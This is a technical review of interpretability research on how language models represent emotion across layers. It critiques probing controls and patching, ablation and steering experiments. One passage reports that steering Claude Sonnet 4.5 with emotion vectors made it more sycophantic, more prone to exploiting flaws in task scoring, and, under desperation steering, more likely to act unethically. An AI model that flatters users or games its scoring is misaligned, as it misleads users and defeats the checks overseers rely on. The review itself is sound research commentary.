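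Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral valence from context. The transfer result rules out a probe that has only memorized which words go with which label. But "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasant words, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant ones, so a probe could transfer between constructions by detecting how pleasant the individual words are, without using how they combine. Word counts can't capture this similarity between words, which makes them too weak a baseline for transfer. A probe on the averaged input vectors, trained and tested on the same constructions as the original probe, would show how much the model's layers add.

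Keeman could run the same kind of test by training the two-way probe on seven emotions with their controls and testing it on the eighth. A general signal for emotional content should carry over to the eighth emotion, and more so than vocabulary tied to particular situations would.

### Noise tolerance after accuracy saturates

When accuracy has reached its ceiling, a probe can still differ in how much disturbance it survives. Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the held-out activations and records the smallest noise level $\sigma$ at which accuracy falls below 60%:

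$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma : A(f_\ell,\ h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the probe for layer $\ell$ and $A$ is its accuracy. He calls a layer fragile if this critical noise is low. The critical noise can be high because the two groups are far apart, or because the network encodes the distinction in many directions and noise rarely destroys all of them.

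In the test with words like "betrayed", average critical noise falls from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy barely changes. At the end of training, late layers tolerate about seven times as much noise as early ones. Activation size explains most of both results, so they are weak evidence of an important change in how the model represents morality. Typical activations are about eight times as large in late layers as in early ones, so the same amount of noise disturbs an early layer far more.

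After he rescaled every layer to the same typical size, average critical noise stayed nearly flat over training (13.8 and 15.0 at the same two steps). The late layers' advantage shrank to about a factor of two. He doesn't claim that the remaining advantage is real, because layers also differ in how their variance is spread across directions.

Comparisons at the same layer are safer than comparisons across layers. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of the model, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong", and one on writings by Darwin. Final probe accuracy is 74 to 75% for all three, but after rescaling, the copy trained on repeated statements tolerates less noise (1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two). The confidence interval for its difference from the fable copy barely excludes zero.

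Anyone using noise tolerance to track Keeman's emotional-neutral separation past its ceiling would therefore have to rescale each layer's activations first. Otherwise the separation would probably seem to keep growing just because the activations get larger in later layers.

### Random labels

A probe with thousands of weights may succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

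Many recent studies shuffle the labels across examples instead, which is a much weaker test. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, probed eight language models for the relation between two elements of a technical drawing, such as "parallel" or "tangent". They measured selectivity with F1 scores:

$$\mathrm{Sel}(\ell) = F_{1,\text{task}}(\ell) - F_{1,\text{shuffled}}(\ell)$$

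The best F1 scores range from 0.678 to 0.720 and selectivity from 0.558 to 0.597, so the probes score about 0.12 on shuffled labels, close to the 0.125 expected by chance with eight labels. Once the labels are shuffled, nothing in a held-out example predicts its label, so even a powerful probe should score at chance. Selectivity is therefore just the F1 score minus chance.

The same problem affects *Reasoning Theater* (2026), whose probe includes an attention mechanism. The probe predicts a model's final answers with 88% accuracy after training on the true labels and 28% after training on random ones. This gap doesn't support the paper's inference that the probe only reads out information and does no extra computation, because random labels give a probe nothing to compute on new questions. A plain linear probe reaches only 32%, so the attention mechanism evidently contributes a great deal.

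Shuffled labels are still useful for finding errors and for showing how high a score can get by chance. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), scores with shuffled labels stay below 0.56 on most of the two-way tasks but reach 0.585 on one. Keeman picks the best of many layers for his eight-way scores, so his scores with shuffled labels would probably be a little above 0.5. An increase that small can't explain a score of 0.933.

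A control task closer to Hewitt and Liang's idea would be a stricter test for Keeman's study. It would randomly assign his 24 combinations of emotion and topic to eight made-up categories of three, with no two combinations in a category sharing an emotion, and train the eight-way probe on those categories. If the probe scored as well on them as on the real emotions, it could be recognizing topics in both cases.

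Giving a probe fewer weights also limits what it can learn by itself. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations to their main directions of variation, which they found using other texts, and still got good accuracy with fewer than 80 weights. This suggests that probes for fairly abstract concepts don't always need thousands of weights.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights. It can't have learned anything about emotion, yet probes trained on its activations often beat chance. Random layers change the vectors but tend to keep similar inputs similar, and random attention still mixes information from earlier words into the last token's vector.

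In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on untrained models score 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks that compare numbers. A probe can reach these scores by learning a value for each number, because the same numbers occur in its training and test examples. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for individual features in three models and reports average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones. It attributes the untrained scores to similarities between input vectors that the random layers preserve.

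Liang and colleagues' results bear more directly on coarse and fine labels. Besides the eight relations between elements, they probed a three-way label for whole drawings, which marks whether the constraints leave some freedom to move, leave none, or are more than needed.

| Label | Chance | F1 gain from training | Best or comparable F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drawing, three labels | 0.333 | 0.041–0.051 | 0.718–0.739 |
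| Two elements, eight labels | 0.125 | 0.174–0.220 | 0.678–0.720 |

On the whole-drawing task, which has fewer labels, the untrained networks already score 0.676 to 0.690, so training adds very little. This task isn't a coarser version of the eight-label task, and part of its score comes from simple cues such as the number of elements in the drawing. But the comparison shows that a high score on a coarse label can depend much less on learning than a similar score on a fine one.

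*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls decodable information emergent only if probes also do better on the trained model than on one with trained word vectors but random layers. Keeman doesn't report any untrained baseline. A baseline like this would be especially informative for Keeman's results, because it keeps what was learned about individual words and removes what the layers learned. If the two-way probe still scored close to 1.000 at layer 4, mixing the words together in random layers would be enough to produce that score, and the early ceiling would be no evidence of a learned mechanism for detecting emotion.

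An untrained network can also give a misleadingly low baseline. Reblitz-Richardson's probes score 59% on the untrained network (step 0) for pairs where word counts reach 86%, although an average of random word vectors should preserve much of the same information. The probes were trained for a fixed number of rounds, which may have been too few for that network's activations, so it is worth reporting a word-count baseline as well.

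### Does a linear probe show a linear representation?

In theory, a linear readout of enough random nonlinear features can recover almost any smooth property of the input, which explains why linear probes can succeed on untrained networks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a general warning based on this result. In its simulation, a linear probe recovers two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network with only about 100 units.

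Real networks don't quite reach that limit. When the paper appeared in October 2026, its tests covered only image models. One of them, DINOv3, represents each image with 768 numbers. A linear probe uses these numbers to recover the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.88. The untrained version reaches 0.33 with a fixed penalty on large probe weights, but 0.66 with a tuned one. An untuned probe can therefore make an untrained network look much less informative than it is.

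Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. One reverses the probe and asks how much of the activations $f(x)$ the labels $z(x)$ can predict:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

Here $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting linear map and offset. This score is low when a property accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, even if the property is perfectly readable. It is 0.18 for trained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained network. Another test checks whether the directions with the most variance carry the property. In the last test, a probe trained on one drawing style is tested on another, and the correlation between predicted and true positions falls from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one.

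Low scores on these tests rule out a representation organized around the property, but the tests can't prove that one exists. Keeman's test of transfer between texts with and without emotion words resembles the last of them, and his eight-way probes do fairly well on it. The two-way probe hasn't been tested this way because the set with emotion words has no neutral texts.

A low reverse score for "emotional" would not refute his account, because a later layer can use a signal that makes up a tiny share of the variance if it reads the right direction. The warning applies more to inferring from a perfect probe score that emotional significance is a major feature of the early layers.

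### Which control removes which explanation

| Rival explanation | Control that would remove it | Status in Keeman's study |
|---|---|---|
| The texts name the emotion | Stories without emotion words | Done in all six models |
| Other words differ between the groups | Trained word-count classifier and a probe on averaged input vectors | Not reported |
| Emotional stories are more vivid | Vivid neutral texts, scored at the saturation layer | Done at layer 10 of one model, which saturates at layer 4 |
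| Emotional stories have more at stake | Neutral texts with high stakes | Not reported |
| The solved examples in the prompt supply the signal | The same prompt without them | Done in one model |
| The eight-way probe recognizes topics | Random categories made of whole topics, or held-out topics | Clustering test with little power |
| The score is luck or a coding error | Shuffled labels | Not reported, but luck is unlikely at these scores |
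| Random mixing of words is enough | Untrained network, and random layers on trained word vectors | Not reported |
| The probe reads more than the last token | A check that the score at the input is exactly at chance | Layer 0 scores vary, which is unexplained |

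## Intervention experiments: does the model use the early signal?

Even if further controls ruled out vocabulary, vivid writing and random mixing as explanations, a probe could only show that emotional and neutral stories differ at layer 4. Later layers might not use the difference. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a grammatical property such as tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the activations. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it then predicted words. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on a property.

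To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Several groups have done this for emotion, but mostly in the middle and late layers. None of the experiments described here removes the early emotional-versus-neutral signal to test whether the model can still tell emotions apart.

### Patching, ablation and steering

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a source text and saves the vector at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on a target text, replaces the vector at the same place with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the source is a story about rage and the target is a story about grief, and the answer changes from "grief" to "rage", the saved vector contained enough information to determine the answer.

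Ablation removes something instead. One version, often called a knockout, sets the output of a layer's attention or MLP part to zero. Another removes only the part of a vector that lies along certain directions:

$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^{\top} h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, and $\beta$ is the fraction to remove, with 1 meaning complete removal. If the output gets worse, the model may have needed the removed information. But the altered vector may also be so unusual that later layers can't process it properly, so a good experiment includes equally large removals along random directions for comparison.

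Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. The direction is usually the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. For the activation $(3, 4)$ and the direction $(1, 0)$, complete ablation gives $(0, 4)$ and steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$.

Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Random directions can also change the output. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) steered two small Qwen models along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. This changed the output less than the most effective of 50 random directions, until they removed from the emotion direction patterns that are common in neutral text.

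Steering can fail even when the model contains the relevant information. In the speech model studied in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a probe at layer 24 distinguishes angry, happy and surprised speech with 68% accuracy, where chance is 33%. But the steering directions for these emotions are so similar that adding them can't reliably produce one emotion rather than another.

### Where patching changes the answer

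Tak and colleagues copied the last token's vector from a text expressing one emotion into the model's run on a text expressing another. In Llama 3.2 1B, this patch has no effect in the early layers. From layer 10 of 16, it usually makes the model answer with the first text's emotion. Tak and colleagues note that patches in the last layers are expected to work, because by then the vector contains nearly everything that determines the next word.

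Their experiments patching attention and MLP outputs separately are more informative, because these patches succeed only in the middle layers. In the same model, attention outputs transfer the emotion at layers 9 to 11, and MLP outputs do so slightly later. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers collects emotional information from the text and that the MLPs then process it. Knockouts also suggest that these layers matter. A task with similar syntax but no emotional content depends mainly on the final layers, so the middle layers are not equally important for every task.

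Keeman's two-way probe reaches its ceiling at layer 4 of this model, where patches still have no effect. The model may nonetheless use the early signal. Both texts in these experiments are emotional, so a signal that only marks a text as emotional would be the same in both, and copying it would change nothing. The patches also leave the target text's words in place, so attention in later layers can collect information from them again. The patches therefore show where the answer becomes fixed at the last token, but not whether the model uses the early signal.

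### What Keeman's patches transfer

Keeman patched the colon's vector between texts within each of his two sets. He also patched it from texts with emotion words into vignettes without them. For each of the three models he lists, the table gives the success rate at the best layer, with that layer's depth in brackets.

| Model | Within texts with emotion words | Within vignettes | Between sets, same emotion | Between sets, different emotions |
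|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 75.0% (0.69) | 44.6% (0.75) | 87.5% (0.69) | 100% (0.56) |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 87.5% (0.81) | 50.0% (0.59) | 87.5% (0.81) | 100% (0.81) |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 87.5% (0.90) | 62.5% (0.62) | 87.5% (0.62) | 100% (0.62) |

The tests between sets are small, with 8 same-emotion pairs and 17 different-emotion pairs. In the text, Keeman gives a range of 75 to 87.5% for the same-emotion pairs.

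Keeman defines a patch as successful if it shifts the model's answer towards the source emotion, both in his description of the method and in the caption of the results figure. By that definition, successfully patching rage into a grief vignette shifts the answer towards rage, so patches between different emotions transfer a particular emotion. Keeman concludes that they don't. He finds it counterintuitive that these patches succeed more often, and explains it by saying that they transfer an "affective salience signal", a general indication that the content is emotionally significant, which helps the model recognize the target text's own emotion. That explanation would only follow if success meant that the model names the target's emotion.

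Keeman's other results also favour the definition as written. In Llama-3-8B instruct, patches within the set of texts with emotion words succeed 87.5% of the time at layer 26, where patches across both sets and emotions always succeed. On the salience reading, replacing the whole vector at this layer would transfer a particular emotion within one set but not between sets. That would also be hard to reconcile with Tak and colleagues' finding that patches from the middle layers onward usually impose the source emotion. Unless Keeman's code computes something other than what he describes, his patches transfer specific emotions.

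The difference that prompted his interpretation comes from one failed pair in each model in the table. Patching succeeded for 7 of the 8 same-emotion pairs and all 17 of the others. If one of the 25 pairs failed at random, there would be a 32% chance of it being a same-emotion pair. Same-emotion pairs are also a poor comparison because the answer can't shift towards the source emotion if the model already gives that emotion.

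If success means that the patched model names the source text's emotion, the experiment supports a different conclusion, that late in the network the vectors for an emotion are compatible whether or not the text names it. This fits the transfer of probes between the two sets. If success means that the model names the target text's emotion, the results are hard to interpret without its accuracy before patching, because a model that already named all 17 emotions correctly and was unaffected by the patches would also score 100%. To show that salience helps, Keeman would need to find that patches from neutral texts do worse than patches from emotional ones.

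The meaning of "shift" is also unclear. If any increase in the source emotion's probability counts, the chance level is about 50%, not the 12.5% Keeman uses, and the smallest model's 44.6% for vignettes would be no better than chance. On any of these readings, the best patches are at 56 to 90% of depth, well after the layers where the two-way probe saturates. They therefore can't show what the early signal does.

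### Knockouts of single layers

Keeman also zeroed the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time and measured how well the model could still name the emotion. He calls a layer critical if accuracy drops by more than 20%.

| Model | Attention, with emotion words | Attention, vignettes | MLP, with emotion words | MLP, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct (16 layers) | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
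| Llama-3.2-1B base (16) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct (32) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B base (32) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B base (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The largest effect he describes comes from removing the attention output at layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B instruct, which lowers accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on vignettes. Tak and colleagues could also transfer emotions by patching attention outputs at this layer, among others, so attention at this depth probably matters for naming emotions in this model.

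Keeman concludes that small models need nearly all their layers to categorize emotions without emotion words. Whether his results support this depends on the intact model's accuracy, which he doesn't report. If accuracy dropped by 91.7 percentage points, the intact model must label at least 88 of the 96 vignettes correctly, which would be remarkable for a model with 1 billion parameters. If 91.7% is instead a share of the original accuracy, the model might have gone from 12 correct answers, which is chance level, to 1. In that case, losing three correct answers would be enough for a layer to count as "critical".

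A knockout can also impair the model's general ability to follow the prompt. Keeman reports that replacing a layer's output with noise gives the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on setting the output to zero. He doesn't report testing the model on an unrelated task with the same stories, such as naming the setting, which would show whether the damage is specific to emotion.

More importantly, Keeman measures only emotion naming after each knockout. He never reruns the two-way probe, so the experiments don't show whether a knockout that impairs categorization spares detection. The case for two mechanisms would be stronger with a double dissociation, a pattern neuropsychologists look for in patients with brain damage. If one patient can speak but not understand, and another can understand but not speak, then neither ability is just an easier version of the other. Here, one knockout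 would have to impair categorization and spare detection, and another would have to do the reverse. Keeman shows only that removing emotion words from the texts lowers the eight-way score while the two-way score stays at its ceiling, which can also happen if the two-way task is simply easier.

A double dissociation could support the claim that detection and categorization are separable mechanisms, but it would count against the staged account, in which the model builds the fine label from the coarse one. On that account, losing detection should impair categorization, while losing categorization should leave detection intact. If a damaged model can no longer detect emotion but still distinguishes grief from terror, categorization doesn't depend on detection.

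### Negative valence early, positive valence late?

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that bad news has its strongest effect 14 to 27% of the way through the layers, and good news 53 to 66% of the way through. The study covers the instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. It uses 100 neutral sentences about academia, careers and personal life, each with a good-news and a bad-news version. For "I just received an email about my PhD program today", the writer is accepted in one version and rejected in the other.

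Venkatesh scores the model's next-token prediction as the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of a second group, which includes "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Most words in the second group are neutral, so a low score may indicate a lack of warmth more than a negative response. Patching activations from the good or bad news into the neutral sentence changes the score, and Venkatesh records the layer where the effect is largest for each sentence.

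The method section doesn't specify which tokens Venkatesh patched, but it can't have been all of them at once. Replacing every vector at a layer would make the rest of the run identical to the good-news or bad-news run, so patching any layer would change the score by the full difference between the two texts. The maximum effect would then correlate almost perfectly with that difference, but for good news in Llama the rank correlation is only 0.14. Venkatesh probably patched one token at a time, as in the appendix's heatmaps, or only the last token, as in the steering experiment.

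The meaning of "maximum" is just as important. It could be the largest change in either direction or the highest signed value. Suppose that patching the last token with bad news at four increasing depths changes the score by 0, −0.2, −1.5 and −3. The strongest effect is at the deepest layer, but the highest signed value is 0, at the shallowest. A signed maximum would therefore place bad news early even if it took effect at the same layers as good news.

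Several details suggest that the maximum is taken over signed changes. Venkatesh defines the effect as the change in the score, and the brightest cells in the heatmaps mark the most positive changes, for bad news as well as good. *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, an earlier blog post on the same kind of experiment, treats a layer as important if patching it strongly shifts the output towards a positive response. But Venkatesh also calls the recorded value a magnitude. Recomputing the peak layers from absolute values would show whether the result still holds.

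The steering results don't clearly support the early location. Adding the good-news direction, taken from a middle or late layer, raises the score of 92 to 100% of neutral sentences. The bad-news direction, taken from an early layer, has only a weak effect in the two Qwen models. Venkatesh describes its effect in Llama as strongly inverted, which may mean that it lowers the score, as a bad-news direction should.

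Even if bad news does take effect early, single words could explain it. Venkatesh notes that words like "rejected" and "failed" may be distinctive enough for shallow layers to detect. An early effect only for bad news would also fit poorly with Keeman's account, since an early stage that detects any emotional content should respond to good news too. If the early peak comes from taking a signed maximum, good and bad news may both have their main effect in the middle layers or later, roughly where Tak and colleagues' patches begin to have an effect.

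### A probe signal that doesn't change the next token

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show how a concept can be strongly present in the activations without determining the next token. They replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, which reproduce MLP outputs as sums of a small number of features. For each prompt, they traced which features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token's probability. They then removed the features that contribute only to the probe, only to the next token, or to both.

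| Features removed | Toxicity score | Prompts with a new next token | Truthfulness score | Prompts with a new next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowers the score by 60% without changing the next token in any prompt. Removing the token-only features changes the next token in every prompt but barely affects the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents a concept and produces its output by separate mechanisms. Unlike Keeman, they measured both effects after each removal, so their results show a double dissociation.

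The separation is much weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowers the truthfulness score by only 29% and changes a quarter of the next tokens, while removing the shared features lowers the score by 93%. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features barely changes the score.

At least part of the toxicity signal comes from features that the model uses for its next token. The features in both graphs account for more of the toxicity score than the probe-only features do, and removing them changes the next token in 38% of prompts. Removing the probe-only features should rarely change the next token, because they are by definition the ones that don't appear in its graph. An unchanged token after their removal therefore doesn't prove that the model makes no use of toxicity.

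The most likely next token is also a narrow measure, because it can stay the same when the probabilities change. After a report that quotes an insult, the model may write "removed" whether or not it has recognized the insult, but recognizing it could affect what the model writes two sentences later. Later layers may also still have enough of the signal to use, since 40% of the toxicity score remains.

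The experiment is a reason to be cautious in interpreting Keeman's early signal. The signal could be strong without affecting the emotion word that follows the colon. Even if knocking out the signal left that word unchanged, this would not prove that the model never uses the signal.

### Interventions on emotion directions

The best evidence that models use representations of emotion comes from steering and from removing directions, though almost all of it concerns particular emotions or valence. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction from negative to positive sentiment and showed that intervening on it changes the output of several models.

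In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotion concepts changes its preferences, how readily it tells users what they want to hear, and how often it exploits flaws in a task's scoring. Steering towards desperation makes unethical actions more likely. The vectors can therefore affect much more than the choice of an emotion word. But they come from about two thirds of the way through the network and represent specific emotions, so the results don't show whether the model needed an earlier, general emotional signal to form them. Anthropic has not released its code, according to *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a blog post about an attempt to find such vectors in Llama 3.1 8B.

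Tak and colleagues steered a different kind of intermediate concept, appraisals, which in psychology are judgements about a situation, such as how pleasant it is or who is responsible for it. When they strengthened the model's representation of the writer's own responsibility, its answer shifted from sadness towards guilt, as appraisal theory predicts. If the model builds emotion categories from something simpler, appraisals are at least as plausible a candidate as a general emotional signal, and this experiment gives them some causal support.

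Khan and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the one needed to test Keeman's claim, but in the reverse direction. They removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions and measured how well the model could tell positive from negative texts. Probes that use only these directions classify tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy in the two models, so the space contains much information about sentiment.

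Removing the emotion component has a much smaller effect. The models lose only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more accuracy than when random directions are removed in a comparable way. On film reviews, the extra losses are 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither is significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues match the size of each change to that of removing a random seven-dimensional space, which typically makes up less than 1% of a vector in these models. They therefore probably removed only part of the emotion component, and removing all of it might reduce accuracy further. Even so, the contrast with the probe scores illustrates why decodability is a poor measure of whether a model uses a signal.

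Removing readable directions has a similar range of effects in other models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) studies a model that recognizes emotions in photographs of faces. Completely removing the space of six emotion vectors lowers its accuracy from 0.993 to 0.814 on one dataset and from 0.986 to 0.781 on another, so the vectors matter, but the model still recognizes the emotion in most faces without them. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes empathy directions that a probe can read well, but removing them has little practical effect, except for one direction in a Gemma model.

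### How later layers can compensate

If removing the signal has little effect, the model may not need it, or may get the same information elsewhere. For example, if several directions in the same layer distinguish emotional from neutral stories, removing one leaves the others, and a probe retrained on the altered activations will find them.

The model can also restore the signal in later layers. If a researcher erases it from the colon's vector at layer 4, attention at layer 5 can collect it again from the words of the story. The altered vector may also change the output of later layers in a way that happens to offset the damage. In either case, the two-way probe would fail just after the intervention and work again a few layers later.

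The knockout results suggest that compensation may be common in larger models. In Gemma-2-9B instruct, no single attention or MLP output is critical for naming emotions, even though the model must use some of its layers for the task. Tak and colleagues note that emotions are harder to transfer in larger models and require patches across more layers, so they used a span of five layers in every model. If knocking out a single layer in a large model has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that a signal at that layer is unimportant.

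But if the signal stays absent from all later layers and the model still names emotions as well as before, the model doesn't need that signal for the task. So the researcher has to check for the signal in every later layer, not just at the layer of the intervention.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test Keeman's account directly by erasing the early distinction between emotional and neutral texts and measuring whether the model can still distinguish the eight emotions. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 vignettes and 192 matched controls, enough to find the direction that separates emotional from neutral texts with half of the pairs and test its removal on the other half.

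At layer 4, say, the simplest choice of direction is the difference between the average vectors for emotional and neutral texts, scaled to length 1 and written $w$. The intervention then gives every vignette the average neutral value along that direction:

$$h' = h - \left(w^{\top}h - w^{\top}\mu_{\text{neutral}}\right)w$$

Here $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$ is the average neutral vector. Later layers receive a representation of the story whose component along $w$ is neutral and which is otherwise unchanged. This is safer than setting the component to zero, because zero may be an unusual value for this direction. If a new two-way probe still works on held-out texts, the researcher has to find the direction it uses, remove that direction too, and repeat until held-out AUROC is close to 0.5. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties in much the same way.

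If the signal is erased only at the colon, the model could recover it from the story's tokens, so the intervention should cover those tokens too. It should also span several early layers, up to the one where the eight emotions first become clearly readable. Running the two-way probe at each later layer would show whether the signal returns.

Researchers should measure both the emotion the model names and the scores of an eight-way probe in later layers. Before looking at these results, they should check that an eight-way probe at the layer of the intervention does as well after the erasure as it did before. The direction from neutral to emotional may overlap with directions that separate grief from terror. If so, the erasure would directly remove some of the information about the fine label, and categorization would get worse even if no later layer used the coarse signal.

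Keido Labs' ongoing study could help here. If detection and categorization do occupy perpendicular directions, removing one should leave the other intact at that layer. But later layers could still use one signal to compute the other, so the erasure would still be necessary to test this.

The experiment needs two controls, one that makes changes of the same size in random directions and one that erases another property readable at the same layer, such as whether a story takes place at work or at home. It also needs a question about the same stories that doesn't involve emotion. If erasing the emotional signal impairs emotion categorization far more than the controls do, and leaves answers to the other question largely unaffected, later layers probably need the early signal to distinguish emotions. If categorization stays intact while the signal remains absent, Keeman's staged account is wrong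 for that model and task. If the signal returns a few layers later, the experiment is inconclusive, and the researcher has to extend the intervention.

The reverse experiment would erase the differences between the eight emotions and test whether the model can still detect emotion. It might not, given the results for multimodal models in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026). Switching off neurons for one emotion impairs recognition of that emotion more than of others, and the study suggests that recognizing neutral speech and faces may depend on suppressing evidence for the other emotions. If language models work this way too, the coarse distinction would come from the fine ones, and a model would detect emotion by recognizing a particular one.

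Keido Labs has announced Alexithymic Gemma, a Gemma model meant to have its affect-recognition circuits suppressed, which could provide part of the answer. The name refers to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. In May 2026, the lab's page still listed the model as "coming soon", with plans to evaluate its behaviour using clinical rubrics. To test the staged account, the lab would also have to report whether the model can still distinguish grief from terror in the vignettes.

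## Evidence that networks process text in stages

Keeman's staged account is one of several possible explanations for why "emotional" becomes readable before the eight emotions. Nobody has yet erased the early signal to see what happens to the later one, so the best evidence on his account comes from studies of how networks in general use their layers. Some of these studies only read the activations, while others also delete, swap or skip layers, and the two kinds support different conclusions.

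### Three accounts of the same probe scores

Suppose a two-way probe reaches its maximum accuracy at layer 4 and an eight-way probe reaches its maximum at layer 10. On the pipeline account, the first four layers detect that a story is emotional, and layers 5 to 10 use that result to identify the emotion. Keeman's description of categorization as mapping detected affect to a specific emotion fits this account.

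In the parallel account, the model computes the coarse and fine concepts separately. By layer 4, some attention heads have gathered a few words that indicate emotion, which is enough to classify the text as "emotional". Other heads take until layer 10 to determine who lost what, and they never use the earlier result. This is possible because layer 10 can read the original words directly from the residual stream.

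On the single-signal account, each layer makes one representation of the story's emotional content a little clearer, so two labels can be told apart at an earlier layer than eight can.

All three accounts produce the same two saturation layers, so Keeman's finding that the two-way probe saturates at 9 to 38% of depth fits each of them. They differ in other predictions:

| | Pipeline | Parallel computations | Single signal |
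|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which labels become readable | Coarse label first | Either can come first, depending on the texts | Depends on the threshold and on how far apart the groups lie |
| Distances between groups of texts | Emotions move apart after emotional and neutral texts have separated | Each distance grows on its own schedule | All distances grow in proportion |
| Erasing the coarse signal early | Fine label fails in later layers | Fine label survives | Fine label loses only what the erasure removed directly |
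| Knocking out components | Early damage impairs both labels, late damage only the fine one | Some damage impairs only the coarse label, some only the fine one | All damage weakens both labels |

The erasure experiment distinguishes a pipeline from both parallel computations and a single signal, and knockouts can distinguish those two from each other. But when the two-way score is at its ceiling, damage to a single signal may lower only the eight-way score, which is also what late damage to a pipeline would do.

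Keeman's attention measurements fit the parallel account slightly better than the others. Keeman compared how much attention goes to emotion words in the two sets of texts. The difference is concentrated in layers 6 to 12 of the 16-layer Llama, 12 to 18 of the 32-layer one and 16 to 28 of the 42-layer Gemma. He says it begins roughly where the two-way probe saturates, but this is true only of the smallest model. In the larger two, the probe saturates at layers 3 to 5, long before the difference appears. The models therefore seem to read the words that name the emotion directly, and late. A pipeline could produce the same pattern if the early signal switched on the later heads, but only an intervention could show this.

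### The classical pipeline in BERT

Engineers used to build language software as a chain of modules. One labelled each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence's grammar, and later ones found names, determined who did what to whom (semantic roles), and matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examines whether BERT arranges the same steps by layer, although it isn't explicitly trained to do any of them.

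They trained probes for eight such tasks. The probe for layer $\ell$ could use that layer and all earlier ones, so its gain over the previous probe, $\Delta_\ell$, shows what the layer adds. They summarized each task by its "expected layer", the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell}$$

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech became readable first, followed by grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order, and each became readable at about the same relative depth.

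Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. After they identified Toronto as the one being "smoked", the label changed to an organization, the sports team. A strict pipeline would settle the type of name before the semantic role. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the order holds on average and that the model can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions. However, the probes show only that the label changed after the role was identified, so it is unclear whether the role caused the change.

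The expected layer can also mislead because it is an average. If a probe's score on a task rises nine points at layer 1 and one point at layer 21, the expected layer is 3, even though the score didn't change there. Tenney and colleagues found that for many tasks the gains are largest in the first seven layers, which they attribute to cases that a probe can guess from shallow cues.

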